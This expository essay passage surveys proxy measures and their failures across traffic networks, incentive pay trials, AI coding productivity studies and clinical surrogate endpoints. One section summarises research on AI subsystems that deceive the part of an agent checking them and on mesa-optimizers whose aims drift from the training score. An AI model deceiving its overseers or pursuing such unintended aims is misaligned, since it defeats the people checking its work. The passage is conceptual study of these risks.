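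The authorities now open a free link road between the midpoints of the two routes. It takes no time to cross and lets drivers use both narrow roads and avoid the wide ones. The first driver to do this takes about 40 minutes and saves 25. Others follow, until all 4,000 are using both narrow roads and everyone takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. Nobody can do better by returning to their old route, since a narrow road and a wide one would now take 40 + 45 = 85 minutes.

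Each driver wants a short journey, measures it correctly and chooses the quickest route available, so the problem is not a poor proxy. Each driver ignores the delay to others. The first to use the link saves 25 minutes and adds a hundredth of a minute to the journeys of 2,000 other people, or 20 minutes altogether, so total travel time falls. If only 500 drivers used the link, the average journey would fall to 64.7 minutes. With 1,000 it would be back at 65, and with more it would be longer than before the link opened.

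The result also depends on the amount of traffic. With only 2,000 drivers, the same link would cut the journey from 55 minutes to 40. The example proves that individually sensible choices can leave everyone worse off, but it does not show how often new roads have this effect.

### When improvements to the parts add up

Principia Cybernetica Web's *Suboptimization* illustrates the general problem with a city's transport. Optimising the streetcars is a suboptimisation if the aim is to optimise public transport as a whole, and even solving every partial problem will not usually optimise the whole. There are exceptions, which economists had studied for longer than anyone else. Hoeber (1953) quotes Hitch's remark that economic theory was the only discipline he knew of that had tried to explore how lower-level and higher-level criteria relate.

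In the simplest exception, the parts are separable. Suppose one owner has two bakeries in different towns that share no staff, money or customers. Nothing one bakery does affects the other, so the owner's total profit is highest when each maximises its own.

When parts share a resource, optimising each part can also optimise the whole if each pays the right price for the resource. Suppose a bakery has an oven available for 100 hours a month. The bread team earns £12 × √*a* from *a* hours, and the cake team earns £16 × √*b* from *b* hours. If oven time is free and the bread team gets there first, it takes all 100 hours and the bakery earns £120. If the bakery instead charges each team £1 an hour, the bread team earns most after the charge by using 36 hours and the cake team by using 64, and neither needs to know anything about the other's business to work this out. Together they use exactly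 100 hours and earn £200 before the charge, which is the most the bakery can earn.

The price works because it equals what the last hour is worth to the other team. At £2 an hour the teams would use only 25 hours between them and earn £100. A manager can find the right price by raising it when the teams ask for too many hours and lowering it when the oven stands idle. In *A Mathematical Note on Sub-Optimization*, Marshall (1953) proved a simple case of the theorem behind a "Golden Rule" that Hitch had discussed for allocating scarce resources. He referred readers to Kenneth Arrow's work in welfare economics for a more general case. The bakery example relies on diminishing returns. If each extra hour were worth more than the one before, each team would want either no hours or as many as it could get, and no price would make them share.

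A price can also deal with the side effects in Braess's network. Suppose each narrow road carries a toll that drivers value as highly as 22.5 minutes of their time. When 500 drivers use the link, time and toll together are equivalent to 90 minutes on every route, so drivers have no reason to switch. The average journey then takes 64.7 minutes. But drivers also pay the toll, so as a group they benefit only if the authorities return the money or spend it on something useful to them.

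In 1953, McKean saw the US Department of Defense trying internal prices. It sold clothing, printing and sea transport to military units instead of providing them free, so the units had to consider the cost. McKean expected this to work for clothes, because people who buy their own from an allowance have a reason to look after them. But he thought that if they also had to buy rifles and hand grenades from the same allowance, their choices might fit the department's aims rather poorly. A soldier who buys fewer grenades keeps the money, but much of the danger falls on others.

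### The second best

In 1956, the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published the theorem of the second best. If one of the conditions for the best outcome cannot be met, reaching the best outcome still attainable generally requires departing from some of the other conditions too. This means that when some prices remain wrong, as they often do, correcting others may do harm.

A hypothetical factory has a monopoly and pollutes. One buyer would pay £100 for its product, the next £99, and so on. Each unit costs £20 to make and causes £50 of damage. If the factory sells *Q* units, the net benefit to society is £(30*Q* − *Q*²/2), treating *Q* as continuous. The excessive monopoly price reduces output and ignoring the pollution increases it, so the two faults partly cancel out.

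| Policy | Units sold | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Monopoly, no pollution tax | 40 | £400 |
| Competition, no pollution tax | 80 | −£800 |
| Monopoly, £50 tax per unit | 15 | £337.50 |
| Competition, £50 tax per unit | 30 | £450 |

Breaking up the monopoly without taxing the pollution doubles both production and the damage, which turns a benefit into a loss. Taxing the pollution at its full cost while leaving the monopoly in place also makes matters worse. Doing both gives the best result. If the monopoly has to stay, a tax of £20, well below the cost of the damage, would achieve the same result.

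The theorem implies that nobody can assume a partial reform will succeed without looking at the other faults. For example, a firm that corrects one department's measure may find that the old error had been offsetting an error elsewhere. The theorem does not imply that partial reforms usually fail.

### Parts with aims of their own

The same difficulty can arise within a single decision-maker. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys unsolved problems in the theory of agents that are part of the world they act on. One is subsystem alignment, the problem of ensuring that the parts of an agent do not work against each other.

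An agent with a large task usually has to break it into subgoals. Their example is a house-building agent that sets up a subsystem to build stairs. If the subsystem optimises only the stairs, it might propose a grand staircase that leaves no room for bedrooms. Its aim has to "point back" to the main goal, so that it pursues good stairs for a particular house. But if the subsystem must therefore consider everything that matters about a house, the agent has put a second house-builder inside itself and has not made the task any smaller. McKean's advice has the same limit, since a department that weighed everything top executives care about would be doing their job as well as its own.

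The larger system also has to check the subsystem's work, and it can only do so through what it observes. Demski and Garrabrant ask how it can instruct a subsystem to do a job, rather than to convince the larger system that it is doing the job, without giving it the entire goal. They imagine an agent with one part that forms beliefs and another that acts and uses those beliefs to judge its own success. If the acting part becomes much more capable, it may do better by deceiving the belief-forming part than by achieving anything. They admit that treating the parts as separate agents is not very realistic, but conclude that a design should not depend on its parts being equally powerful.

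Some subsystems may have aims that nobody chose. Machine-learning researchers often search automatically for a program that performs well instead of writing one themselves. If the search is powerful enough, the program it finds may itself search for ways to achieve some aim. Demski and Garrabrant call such a program a "mesa-optimizer". For example, a search for a good pizza-maker might find one that aims at kneading dough and chopping ingredients. Pursuing that aim produces pizza under the conditions of the search, but may not in new conditions. The program's aim may therefore differ from the score used in the search, which may itself differ from what people want.

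These arguments are conceptual, and the survey includes no experiments. Demski and Garrabrant think the problem might not be very hard for subsystems that people design completely. Search is harder because nobody has specified the parts.

### AI coding tools and the rest of software production

Software developers work in stages that leave detailed records, so researchers can compare a gain at one stage with what happens later. A developer records a set of code changes as a commit, then submits a pull request, a request to merge them into the shared code. Other people normally review the changes before the merge. A release is a version of the software packaged for users.

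In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured in merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. It compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and accounted for company-wide trends by using colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months.

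Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He and colleagues attribute only part of the increase to AI. Their main estimate is a 46% gain at the April 2026 level of use. Two other methods put the average effect of adoption at about 14% and 18%. Neither figure was statistically significant at the 5% level, but these methods probably understate an effect that grows with use.

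There was little sign of gaming. Developers could have split their work into smaller pull requests, but the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain.

The problems appeared at the next stage, review. The company's total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The company sent much of the work around this slow stage, whereas in the production line it had piled up in front. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The company's target measured the extra output but not the change in who was checking it.

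It is not clear that the company was worse off. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but their measures would miss many defects, service failures and code that is hard to maintain. The company can now review more code to the same standard if the AI reviewers are as good as the people they replaced, but if they are worse, it has lowered its standards and the harm may take years to appear. The study covers only one company, which did not limit its spending on AI tools, and developers chose when to start using them. The researchers therefore regard the gains as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

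Automated review may not relieve the remaining human reviewers, either. In a survey in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers who used AI review did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume and pace of reviews.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, examined whether the gain extended to finished software and its users. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from exactly a year earlier, because developers in the same period who seemed not to use AI might have been using it privately. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting each of three successive kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work on their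 own.

| Stage | Output with all three kinds of tool, as a multiple of output without them |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with further effort, such as human review. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero, neither can replace the other, as in the production line, where the slower stage sets the output. They estimate it at 0.25, which is close to zero.

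Suppose that in this model human effort stays the same and a 1% increase in code initially raises the next stage's output by 0.5%. If the elasticity of substitution between code and human effort is 0.25, doubling the code raises that output by 21%, and an unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26%.

The researchers also looked at the Apple App Store, the Google Play Store, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, a site for downloading software. The number of new apps rose overall from mid-2025, although it changed little on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months, inferred from ratings or downloads, did not increase in any of the four. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may not have found them yet, and the data don't show which.

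Developers still released more software than before, so this is evidence of attenuation rather than harm. It also isn't a test of Goodhart's law, because nobody in the study had made commits a target. Some of the attenuation may come from the units. If an AI tool writes longer code for the same job, the number of lines rises even if no work is waiting for review. The developers' records cover only public projects, and the estimate for releases uses only developers who had published a release shortly before adopting the tools. The data mostly exclude software that companies build for their own use, where the benefits might differ.

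## Experiments in which people were rewarded by a measure

The programmers in the GitHub study earned nothing extra for a commit. Experiments in schools, factories and laboratories have tested the effects of rewarding people for a measured result. Economists had already modelled when such rewards should do harm, and their model makes the experiments easier to understand.

### Paying for one task out of two

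Suppose a worker has two tasks and puts effort *a* into one and *b* into the other. Each unit of effort on either task is worth £1 to her employer. Effort is tiring, and its cost to her is (*a*² + *b*²)/2 pounds. The employer can measure only the first task, so he pays her a salary plus *r* pounds per unit of *a*.

She adds effort to the first task until another unit would cost her as much as it earns, which happens when *a* = *r*. She puts no effort into the second. The value of her work minus the cost of her effort is *r* − *r*²/2.

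| Reward per unit of *a* | *a* | *b* | Value of the work | Cost of effort | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | 0 | 0 | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| £1 | 1 | 0 | £1 | £0.50 | £0.50 |
| £2 | 2 | 0 | £2 | £2 | £0 |
| £3 | 3 | 0 | £3 | £4.50 | −£1.50 |
| Best division of effort | 1 | 1 | £2 | £1 | £1 |

A reward of £1 achieves half of what is possible. A higher reward over-optimises the measure, and above £2 the result is worse than with no reward. The loss comes from effort that costs more than it produces. The worker's output never falls, so an employer who looked only at output would miss the loss.

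*Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons, 2001) uses this cost function in a more general model, where the tasks can have different weights in the value and in the measure. One arrow represents how the value responds to the two tasks, here (1, 1), and another represents how the measure responds, here (1, 0). The best reward achieves a share of the possible net value equal to the squared cosine of the angle between the arrows. At 45 degrees, as in the table, the share is one half. At 90 degrees it is zero, and at wider angles any positive reward does harm.

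Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, calls this kind of misdirection "distortion" and treats it as one of two properties that determine how useful a measure is. The other is risk, which matters because workers dislike having their pay depend on luck. A measure can be highly correlated with value and still be distorted. In Gibbons's example, a division's accounting earnings and its firm's share price may rise and fall together with the business cycle, but a manager paid on earnings can still neglect the long-term work that the share price reflects.

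### When the tasks compete

In the table, the worker puts no effort into the second task with or without a reward for the first, so the reward doesn't reduce that effort. As Gibbons points out, his cost function leaves out competition between tasks for the worker's attention. Critics of paying teachers by test scores worried about this competition. They expected teachers to give up on curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to concentrate on the basic skills in the tests.

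In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) assumed that people do some work willingly without a bonus and will divide it as their employer asks. Suppose a teacher is happy to spend ten hours a week preparing lessons, five on tested skills and five on untested ones, and doesn't mind which she works on. If the school starts paying her even a tiny bonus for test results, she earns most by spending all ten hours on tested skills. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that when the unmeasured task is essential and effort moves this freely between tasks, the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus.

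Effort is usually less mobile than this. For a teacher who does some of both kinds of work and is not worried about risk, their result for the best reward on the tested skill simplifies to

*r* = *V*₁ − *k* × *V*₂.

*V*₁ and *V*₂ are the values of a little more effort on tested and untested skills. The number *k* is positive if work on tested skills makes further work on untested skills harder for the teacher, and negative if it makes that work easier. If both kinds of effort are worth £1, the best reward is £1 when *k* is 0, 50p when *k* is 0.5 and nothing when *k* is 1. If *k* is −0.5, the best reward is £1.50, because rewarding tested work now also encourages untested work.

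Holmstrom and Milgrom thought this helped to explain why so many employers pay fixed wages. Fast-food chains, for example, let franchisees keep at least 90% of their sales revenue but typically give the managers of company-owned restaurants no explicit bonus for sales or profit. A manager with a sales bonus might neglect the restaurant's long-term value, because the chain owns it. *Misaligned Agents* (Chaigneau, 2026), a theoretical paper, finds that firms can still use strong rewards if they hire managers who personally favour the poorly measured part of the job.

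The model therefore predicts harm in some jobs and benefits in others. An experimenter has to measure the unrewarded work to find out which.

### Prizes for teachers in Kenya

In 1998 a Dutch charity, International Child Support, began a two-year programme that offered prizes to teachers at 50 primary schools in western Kenya. The schools were chosen at random from 100 that the education ministry considered especially in need of help. Schools won by having a high average score in the district's government exams or by improving on their earlier average, and pupils who missed an exam counted as scoring very low. All eligible teachers in a winning school received a prize, such as a suit, a tea set or bed linen, worth 21% to 43% of a typical teacher's monthly salary.

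*Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) compared the two groups of schools. The study had a held-out measure because the charity also set its own exams in all 100 schools and gave no prizes for the results. The table shows the programme's estimated effects in its second year. A gain of 0.1 standard deviations would move a pupil from the 50th percentile of the class to the 54th.

| Outcome | Effect of the prizes |
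|---|---|
| Score on the prize formula | +0.22 standard deviations |
| Marks in the government exams | +0.14 standard deviations |
| Marks in the charity's exams | −0.02 standard deviations |
| Pupils sitting the government exams | +7.0 percentage points |
| Headmasters reporting extra exam preparation | +7.4 percentage points |
| Teacher attendance | +0.2 percentage points |

About two-thirds of the gain on the formula came from getting more pupils to sit the exams, and one-third from higher marks. The dropout rate hardly changed, so the extra candidates were pupils who were enrolled anyway. Teachers were still absent about a fifth of the time. Pupils reported no more homework than before, although 75% of the teachers surveyed claimed to have increased it because of the programme.

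Some of the rise in marks probably came from exam technique. Teachers in preparation sessions told pupils not to leave multiple-choice questions blank. On the harder questions in the charity's English exam, pupils in the prize schools gained more on multiple-choice questions than on fill-in questions.

This is good evidence that the prize formula became a less reliable guide to learning, but the evidence that learning failed to improve is weaker. The estimate for the charity's exams is close to zero, but its 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 0.14 standard deviations to a gain of about 0.11. The difference between the effects on the two sets of exams was not statistically significant either. The prizes might have harmed pupils' wider learning if exam preparation had displaced better teaching, but Glewwe and colleagues saw no sign of such harm.

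### Bonuses for teachers in India

Muralidharan and Sundararaman's *Teacher Performance Pay* (2011) reports a larger trial, which began in 2005 in 300 government primary schools in rural Andhra Pradesh. In 100 schools, each teacher could earn a bonus for their own pupils' average improvement in mathematics and language. In another 100, all the teachers received the same bonus, based on the whole school's improvement. The remaining 100 offered no bonus. The researchers expected the bonuses to average about 3% of a teacher's annual salary.

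The researchers designed the scheme to make gaming difficult. Every pupil's improvement counted towards the average, so teachers had little reason to concentrate on those close to a pass mark. In the first year, the scheme treated pupils who took the initial test but missed the final one as having made no progress; in the second, it treated them as having lost five percentage points. Outside teams ran the tests, checked the pupils' identities and marked the papers centrally. Even so, the researchers found two cases of cheating in the second year, which they excluded from the results.

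| Subject | Did it earn a bonus? | Effect after two years (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Yes | +0.27 |
| Language | Yes | +0.17 |
| Science | No | +0.11 |
| Social studies | No | +0.18 |

Scores in science and social studies rose, though they should have fallen if teachers had taken time from those subjects to earn their bonuses. Muralidharan and Sundararaman found that gains in mathematics and language accounted for most of the improvement, with language generally mattering more. A child who reads better can learn more from a science book. In the model's terms, the subjects supported each other instead of competing.

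The gains in the rewarded subjects were also broader than those in Kenya. Pupils improved about as much on new questions as on ones from earlier tests. They improved as much on unfamiliar problems designed to test understanding as on standard textbook exercises. In five of six comparisons, gains on multiple-choice questions did not differ significantly from gains on other questions.

Glewwe and colleagues discussed an earlier version of the Indian results and were not sure that they showed deeper learning. Some questions in every subject were multiple choice, so exam technique could have helped in science and social studies too. Pupils made similar gains on questions that were not multiple choice, which weakens that explanation, although practice at taking tests may help with those as well. Social Programs That Work's *Evidence Summary for Teacher Performance Pay in India* rates the trial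 as well conducted and accepts that pupils gained in all four subjects.

The researchers also gave another 200 schools either an extra teacher or a grant for materials, which cost about as much as the bonuses or more. Scores in those schools rose by 0.09 standard deviations on average, compared with 0.22 in the schools that offered bonuses.

### Quantity and quality in Chinese factories

Factory work allows a more direct test of whether tasks compete, because a worker who hurries to make more units has less time to make each one well. In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (2013), Hong, Hossain, List and Tanaka gave 126 workers in Chinese factories a piece-rate bonus for some of their output and tracked both quantity and quality, with more than 2,200 observations. Under the bonus, workers made more units but quality fell. The effects were much stronger among workers whose basic pay was a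 flat wage than among those already on piece rates, who had a reason to put quantity first even before the bonus.

This is the trade-off that Holmstrom and Milgrom described. Whether the bonus made the factories worse off depends on the cost of a defect. In an invented example, a worker goes from making 100 units with 2 defects to making 110 with 4, which is 8 more good units and 2 more defective ones. If each good unit earns £1, the change is worthwhile, before the cost of the bonus, as long as each defect costs less than £4. A defect might cost less than that in a toy, but it would cost more in a brake.

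Piece rates can also work well when there is little unrewarded work to neglect. Gibbons cites a windscreen-fitting firm whose output rose after it replaced salaries with piece rates, partly because they attracted and kept faster workers. He adds that few jobs are as narrow or as easy to monitor.

### Treating the measure as the goal

In the multitask model, workers know that the measure differs from the goal but still do what the measure rewards. Accounting researchers have also studied surrogation, in which managers lose sight of the difference. For example, a shop that wants loyal customers might track loyalty with a satisfaction survey. A manager who has surrogated treats a higher survey score as though it were loyalty, and might approve a change that raises the score but drives customers away.

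The two explanations predict different behaviour once the bonus ends. A manager who pursued the score only for the money should go back to pursuing loyalty, but one who has surrogated may continue to pursue the score. Surrogation may also explain Ridgway's 1956 observation that employees treated figures collected for information as a definition of their job.

*Lost in Translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012) tested how pay affects surrogation, which is mistaking a measure for the thing it stands for. People in a laboratory played managers carrying out a company's strategy, and those paid on a single measure of the strategy surrogated more than those paid on several. It is easier to remember that no measure is the goal when there are several and they disagree. In a further experiment, published in 2013, the same researchers found less surrogation among people who had helped to choose the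 strategy.

These experiments show that a reward can change how people think about a measure as well as how hard they pursue it. But the participants had only just learned about an imaginary company. Real managers meet customers and see sales figures, which might correct the mistake, though they may also be judged by the same measure for years.

### Why the results differed

Low teaching effort and a heavy focus on exams may not explain the good results in India, because Kenyan teachers were absent almost as often and exams mattered a great deal there too. Muralidharan and Sundararaman expected limited harm in India because so little teaching was going on beforehand. In a national survey, a quarter of Indian teachers were absent on a given day and fewer than half were teaching, so a bonus could add effort without taking it from anything else. The researchers also suspected that Indian schools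 already focused so heavily on exams that drilling pupils was not very different from normal good practice.

Teachers in Kenya and India responded to the incentives in fairly similar ways. Their attendance did not improve in either country. In India, 64% of teachers in the bonus schools reported special preparation for the tests, compared with 32% in the other schools, and they were about twice as likely to give practice tests. Glewwe and colleagues treated extra preparation in Kenya as a sign that teachers were aiming narrowly at the exam, but in India similar activities accompanied gains in subjects that earned no bonus.

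Getting more pupils to sit the exams was an easier way to win under the Kenyan formula than under the Indian scheme. Kenyan parents had to pay about $2 for a child to sit the government exams, and in the second year only 59% of pupils took them. Those who did averaged 38 marks, while an absent pupil counted as about 13. Persuading one absent pupil of average ability to sit the exams therefore added about 25 marks to the school's total, as much as raising the marks of 15 other pupils by 1.7 each, the programme's average effect. Indian schools had less to gain this way, since only about 8% of pupils in the comparison schools missed the tests at the end of the first year.

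The Indian bonuses were also worth more. Roughly half the Kenyan schools won prizes, so the average prize across all the schools was a little over 1% of a year's salary, compared with the planned 3% in India. Half the Indian schools offering bonuses paid teachers individually, and after two years those schools had gained 0.28 standard deviations, compared with 0.15 in the schools with a shared bonus. The difference was significant only at the 10% level, but it suggests that stronger incentives produced more learning, at least within this range. Glewwe and colleagues had similarly suggested that small shared rewards might encourage shortcuts while larger individual ones might encourage real teaching, though they recognised that larger rewards could also lead to more cheating.

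No trial tested these explanations against each other. The trials differed in country, scheme and held-out measure, and Glewwe and colleagues said they could not tell which difference mattered. Performance pay can also fail to affect the measure. Muralidharan and Sundararaman cite trials in New York and Tennessee in which it had no effect on pupils' learning.

The Chinese result is easier to explain because time spent on quantity can't be spent on quality, whereas better reading can help a pupil in every lesson.

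### What short trials can miss

People take time to learn how a scheme works. In Kenya, the gain on the prize formula rose from 0.13 standard deviations in the first year to 0.22 in the second, and some teachers had not realised until the first prize ceremony that absent pupils lowered their chances. A one-year trial would have underestimated the response, including the part aimed only at the measure. National school accountability schemes, which give teachers much longer to learn, have led some to cheat.

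Lasting benefits also take time to show. After the Kenyan prizes ended, the gain on the formula disappeared, but the estimates for exam marks were too imprecise to tell whether pupils had kept all of their gain or lost all of it. In India, the bonuses continued in some schools for five years. Pupils who spent all of primary school under individual bonuses finished 0.52 standard deviations ahead in science and 0.3 ahead in social studies, which also carried no bonus. Individual bonuses therefore still benefited pupils after teachers had had five years to find ways around the rules. The effects of shared bonuses were smaller and no longer statistically significant by the end of primary school.

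A permanent scheme might also change who becomes a teacher, which neither trial could test. Muralidharan and Sundararaman thought it might attract better teachers, because those who most favoured performance pay beforehand tended to have the pupils who later improved most. Glewwe and colleagues expected little effect in Kenya, where there was already a queue for teaching jobs.

The rewards in both countries were small, and neither trial raised them step by step, so the results cannot show at what size rewards would begin to do harm. Muralidharan and Sundararaman warned that setting a bonus too high would make distortions more likely. Both trials also judged pupils' learning by written tests, even in the subjects and exams that earned no reward. Holmstrom and Milgrom described critics who worried about curiosity and creative thinking, which neither trial measured.

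## Clinical trials in which a marker improved and patients did not

Researchers in the Kenya and India trials could only compare one written test with another, but medical researchers can compare a laboratory value with whether patients survive. A laboratory value is called a surrogate endpoint when it is used in place of a direct measure of how patients feel, function or survive. Cholesterol responds to a drug within weeks, whereas a trial that counts heart attacks may need thousands of patients and several years.

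Trials that measure both a marker and patients' health provide unusually clear evidence about proxies. Researchers assign the treatment at random, so the groups differ at the start only by chance. Gaming is also unlikely, because it requires someone who knows about the target and gains from reaching it, and a drug's effect on cholesterol doesn't depend on any such person. If the marker improves and more patients die, the reason is probably causal Goodhart, in which an intervention improves the proxy without producing the benefit that usually accompanies it.

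The marker may not cause the disease. Smoking gives people both yellow fingers and lung cancer, but bleaching their fingers would not prevent the cancer. Or the marker may be a cause, but the drug may also do harm in another way. Or improving the marker may help only up to a point, beyond which the treatment does patients more harm than good.

| Trial | Treatment | Marker | Average follow-up | Died with the treatment | Died in the comparison group |
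|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAST | Encainide or flecainide | Extra heartbeats suppressed | 10 months | 8.3% | 3.5% |
| ILLUMINATE | Torcetrapib | HDL cholesterol up 72% | 18 months | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| ACCORD | Intensive lowering of blood sugar | HbA1c of 6.4%, compared with 7.5% | 3.5 years | 5.0% | 4.0% |

### Suppressing extra heartbeats

After a heart attack, people with many extra beats from the heart's lower chambers are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s, many doctors gave them drugs that suppressed the extra beats. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute began the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) in 1987 to test whether this saved lives. According to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, patients first tried the drugs openly, and only those whose extra beats were suppressed went on to the randomised comparison,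 so the trial tested the theory in the patients most likely to benefit if it was true.

The trial stopped using encainide and flecainide in April 1989. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reports a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients taking one of these drugs, compared with 26 among 743 taking a placebo. Arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients in the drug group and 16 in the placebo group. Other heart problems killed 17 and 5, respectively.

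The drugs very probably did harm through an effect other than suppressing extra beats. They slow electrical signals in the heart, which can set off a fatal rhythm in damaged muscle, although the investigators described the mechanism as unknown. The extra beats may also have been only a sign of a damaged heart. The CAST results cannot establish this, because suppressing the beats might have had a benefit that was smaller than the harm. The trial continued until 1991 with a third drug, moricizine, which did not improve survival either.

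### Raising HDL cholesterol

Heart attacks tend to be less common in people with more HDL cholesterol and more common in people with more LDL cholesterol. Torcetrapib blocks CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol from HDL particles to LDL particles, so it raises HDL and lowers LDL. The ILLUMINATE trial gave either torcetrapib or a placebo to 15,067 patients at high risk of heart disease, all of whom also took a statin.

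The American College of Cardiology's *Investigation of Lipid Level Management to Understand its Impact in Atherosclerotic Events* (2010) reports that HDL rose by 34.2 mg/dl with the drug torcetrapib and 0.5 mg/dl without it. LDL fell by 21.5 mg/dl with the drug and barely changed without it. Yet 6.2% of patients taking torcetrapib had a major cardiovascular event, such as a heart attack or stroke, compared with 5.0% of the others. The investigators had planned to follow patients for about four and a half years but stopped after a median of 550 days. The risk of death was 58% higher with torcetrapib (95% confidence interval 14% to 119%). Trials that stop early because of harm tend to overstate its size.

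Torcetrapib also raised blood pressure and levels of aldosterone, a hormone that makes the kidneys retain salt (Nurmohamed, Ditmarsch and Kastelein, 2021, *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors*). The same side effects appeared in animals that have no CETP, so blocking CETP cannot be the cause. *Beyond Body Weight*, a 2026 review of methods for choosing drug doses, attributes the deaths to these effects. But higher blood pressure alone is a poor explanation. Among patients taking torcetrapib, the death rate was 1.5% in those whose blood pressure rose little or not at all and 0.9% in those whose pressure rose more. Some of the extra deaths were from infection and cancer.

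*High-Density Lipoprotein*, a review of HDL research, argues that side effects are highly unlikely to explain the result, because they would have had to cancel the expected benefits as well as cause the observed harm. The review assumes a 25% benefit from lower LDL and a 75% benefit from higher HDL. Together with the 25% rise in events, side effects would have to account for a total of 125%.

Most of that total disappears if raising HDL does nothing, and later trials suggest it does nothing. Dalcetrapib, another CETP blocker, raised HDL by about 30% with almost no effect on LDL or blood pressure, and it did not change the rate of cardiovascular events in a trial of 15,871 patients. Nurmohamed and colleagues also cite genetic studies in which variants that change only HDL were not associated with heart disease. They estimate that lowering LDL by 1 mmol/L reduces cardiovascular risk by about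 22%. At that rate, torcetrapib's effect on LDL should have reduced events by about 13%. The side effects would have had to raise events by about 44% to turn that reduction into a 25% increase, which is a large effect but much easier to believe.

Anacetrapib, a CETP blocker without torcetrapib's side effects, reduced major coronary events. In a trial of 30,449 patients over about four years, 10.8% of those who took it had such an event, compared with 11.8% of those who took a placebo, which is roughly the benefit expected from its effect on LDL. Evacetrapib also lowered LDL but did not reduce cardiovascular events over 26 months, which Nurmohamed and colleagues attribute to the trial's short length. (Their listed affiliations include NewAmsterdam Pharma, which is developing another CETP blocker.) ILLUMINATE therefore seems to have failed both because HDL was not a useful target and because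 torcetrapib did harm in other ways.

### Lowering blood sugar

Doctors track diabetes with HbA1c, the percentage of a patient's haemoglobin that has sugar attached. It reflects average blood sugar over the previous two or three months. Patients with higher HbA1c have more heart disease. The ACCORD trial randomly assigned 10,251 people with type 2 diabetes and a high risk of heart disease to an HbA1c target either below 6.0% or between 7.0% and 7.9%.

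*Effects of intensive glucose lowering in type 2 diabetes* (Gerstein, Miller et al., 2008) reports 257 deaths with intensive treatment and 203 with standard treatment, a difference that was only just statistically significant. *Does intensive therapy of type 2 diabetes help or harm?* (Hoogwerf, 2008) reports 186 non-fatal heart attacks with intensive treatment and 235 with standard treatment. Counting only non-fatal heart attacks would have made intensive treatment look successful.

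In CAST and ILLUMINATE, patients given the drugs were worse off than they would have been without them. ACCORD compared more treatment with less, so it is evidence of over-optimisation, but not evidence that patients would do better if their diabetes were left untreated.

Severe hypoglycaemia, in which blood sugar falls so low that the patient needs help, was an obvious possible explanation for the deaths. It happened to 816 patients in the intensive group and 256 in the standard group. In *The association between symptomatic, severe hypoglycaemia and mortality in type 2 diabetes*, Bonds, Miller and colleagues (2010) found that these patients were more likely to die than others in the same group. But among patients who had an episode, the risk of death was no higher with intensive treatment than with standard. Reviewers judged only one of 451 deaths to be definitely due to hypoglycaemia.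 According to Hoogwerf, no particular drug explained the deaths either.

The extra deaths in ACCORD may have come mainly from what doctors did to patients who could not reach the target, rather than from low blood sugar itself. *Epidemiologic Relationships Between A1C and All-Cause Mortality* (Riddle, Ambrosius and colleagues, 2010) found that intensive treatment appeared to carry a higher risk of death only among patients whose average HbA1c stayed above 7%. In another large trial, ADVANCE, intensive treatment lowered HbA1c to about the same level as in ACCORD without increasing deaths.

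This explanation is uncertain because patients were not randomly assigned to the HbA1c they achieved, and those who stayed above 7% despite intensive treatment may have been sicker to begin with. The same problem affects the comparison of patients who had hypoglycaemia. A 2023 reanalysis, *Protective effect of intensive glucose lowering therapy on all-cause mortality*, claims that intensive treatment reduced deaths after adjusting for patients who switched treatments. That result depends on a statistical model, whereas the excess deaths come from the randomised comparison.

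The timing of treatment may matter too. *Association between On-Treatment Haemoglobin A1c and All-Cause Mortality* contrasts ACCORD with a British trial whose patients had only recently developed diabetes. Long-term follow-up of the British trial found fewer heart attacks and other diseases of the large arteries among patients who had received intensive treatment.

### Markers that did help patients

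In a Scandinavian trial published in 1994, 4,444 people with heart disease took either simvastatin, a statin, or a placebo. The statin lowered LDL by about 35%, and 182 patients taking it died over five years, compared with 256 taking the placebo. Statins also raise the risk of diabetes. Nurmohamed and colleagues cite a trial in which 270 people taking a statin developed diabetes, compared with 216 taking a placebo. For people at high risk of heart disease, this added risk does not outweigh the benefit.

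The evidence that LDL causes heart disease comes from more than statins. Several types of drug and several genetic variants lower LDL in different ways. For each unit by which they lower LDL, the genetic variants reduce heart disease by about the same amount, whichever gene is involved. Unrelated side effects would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

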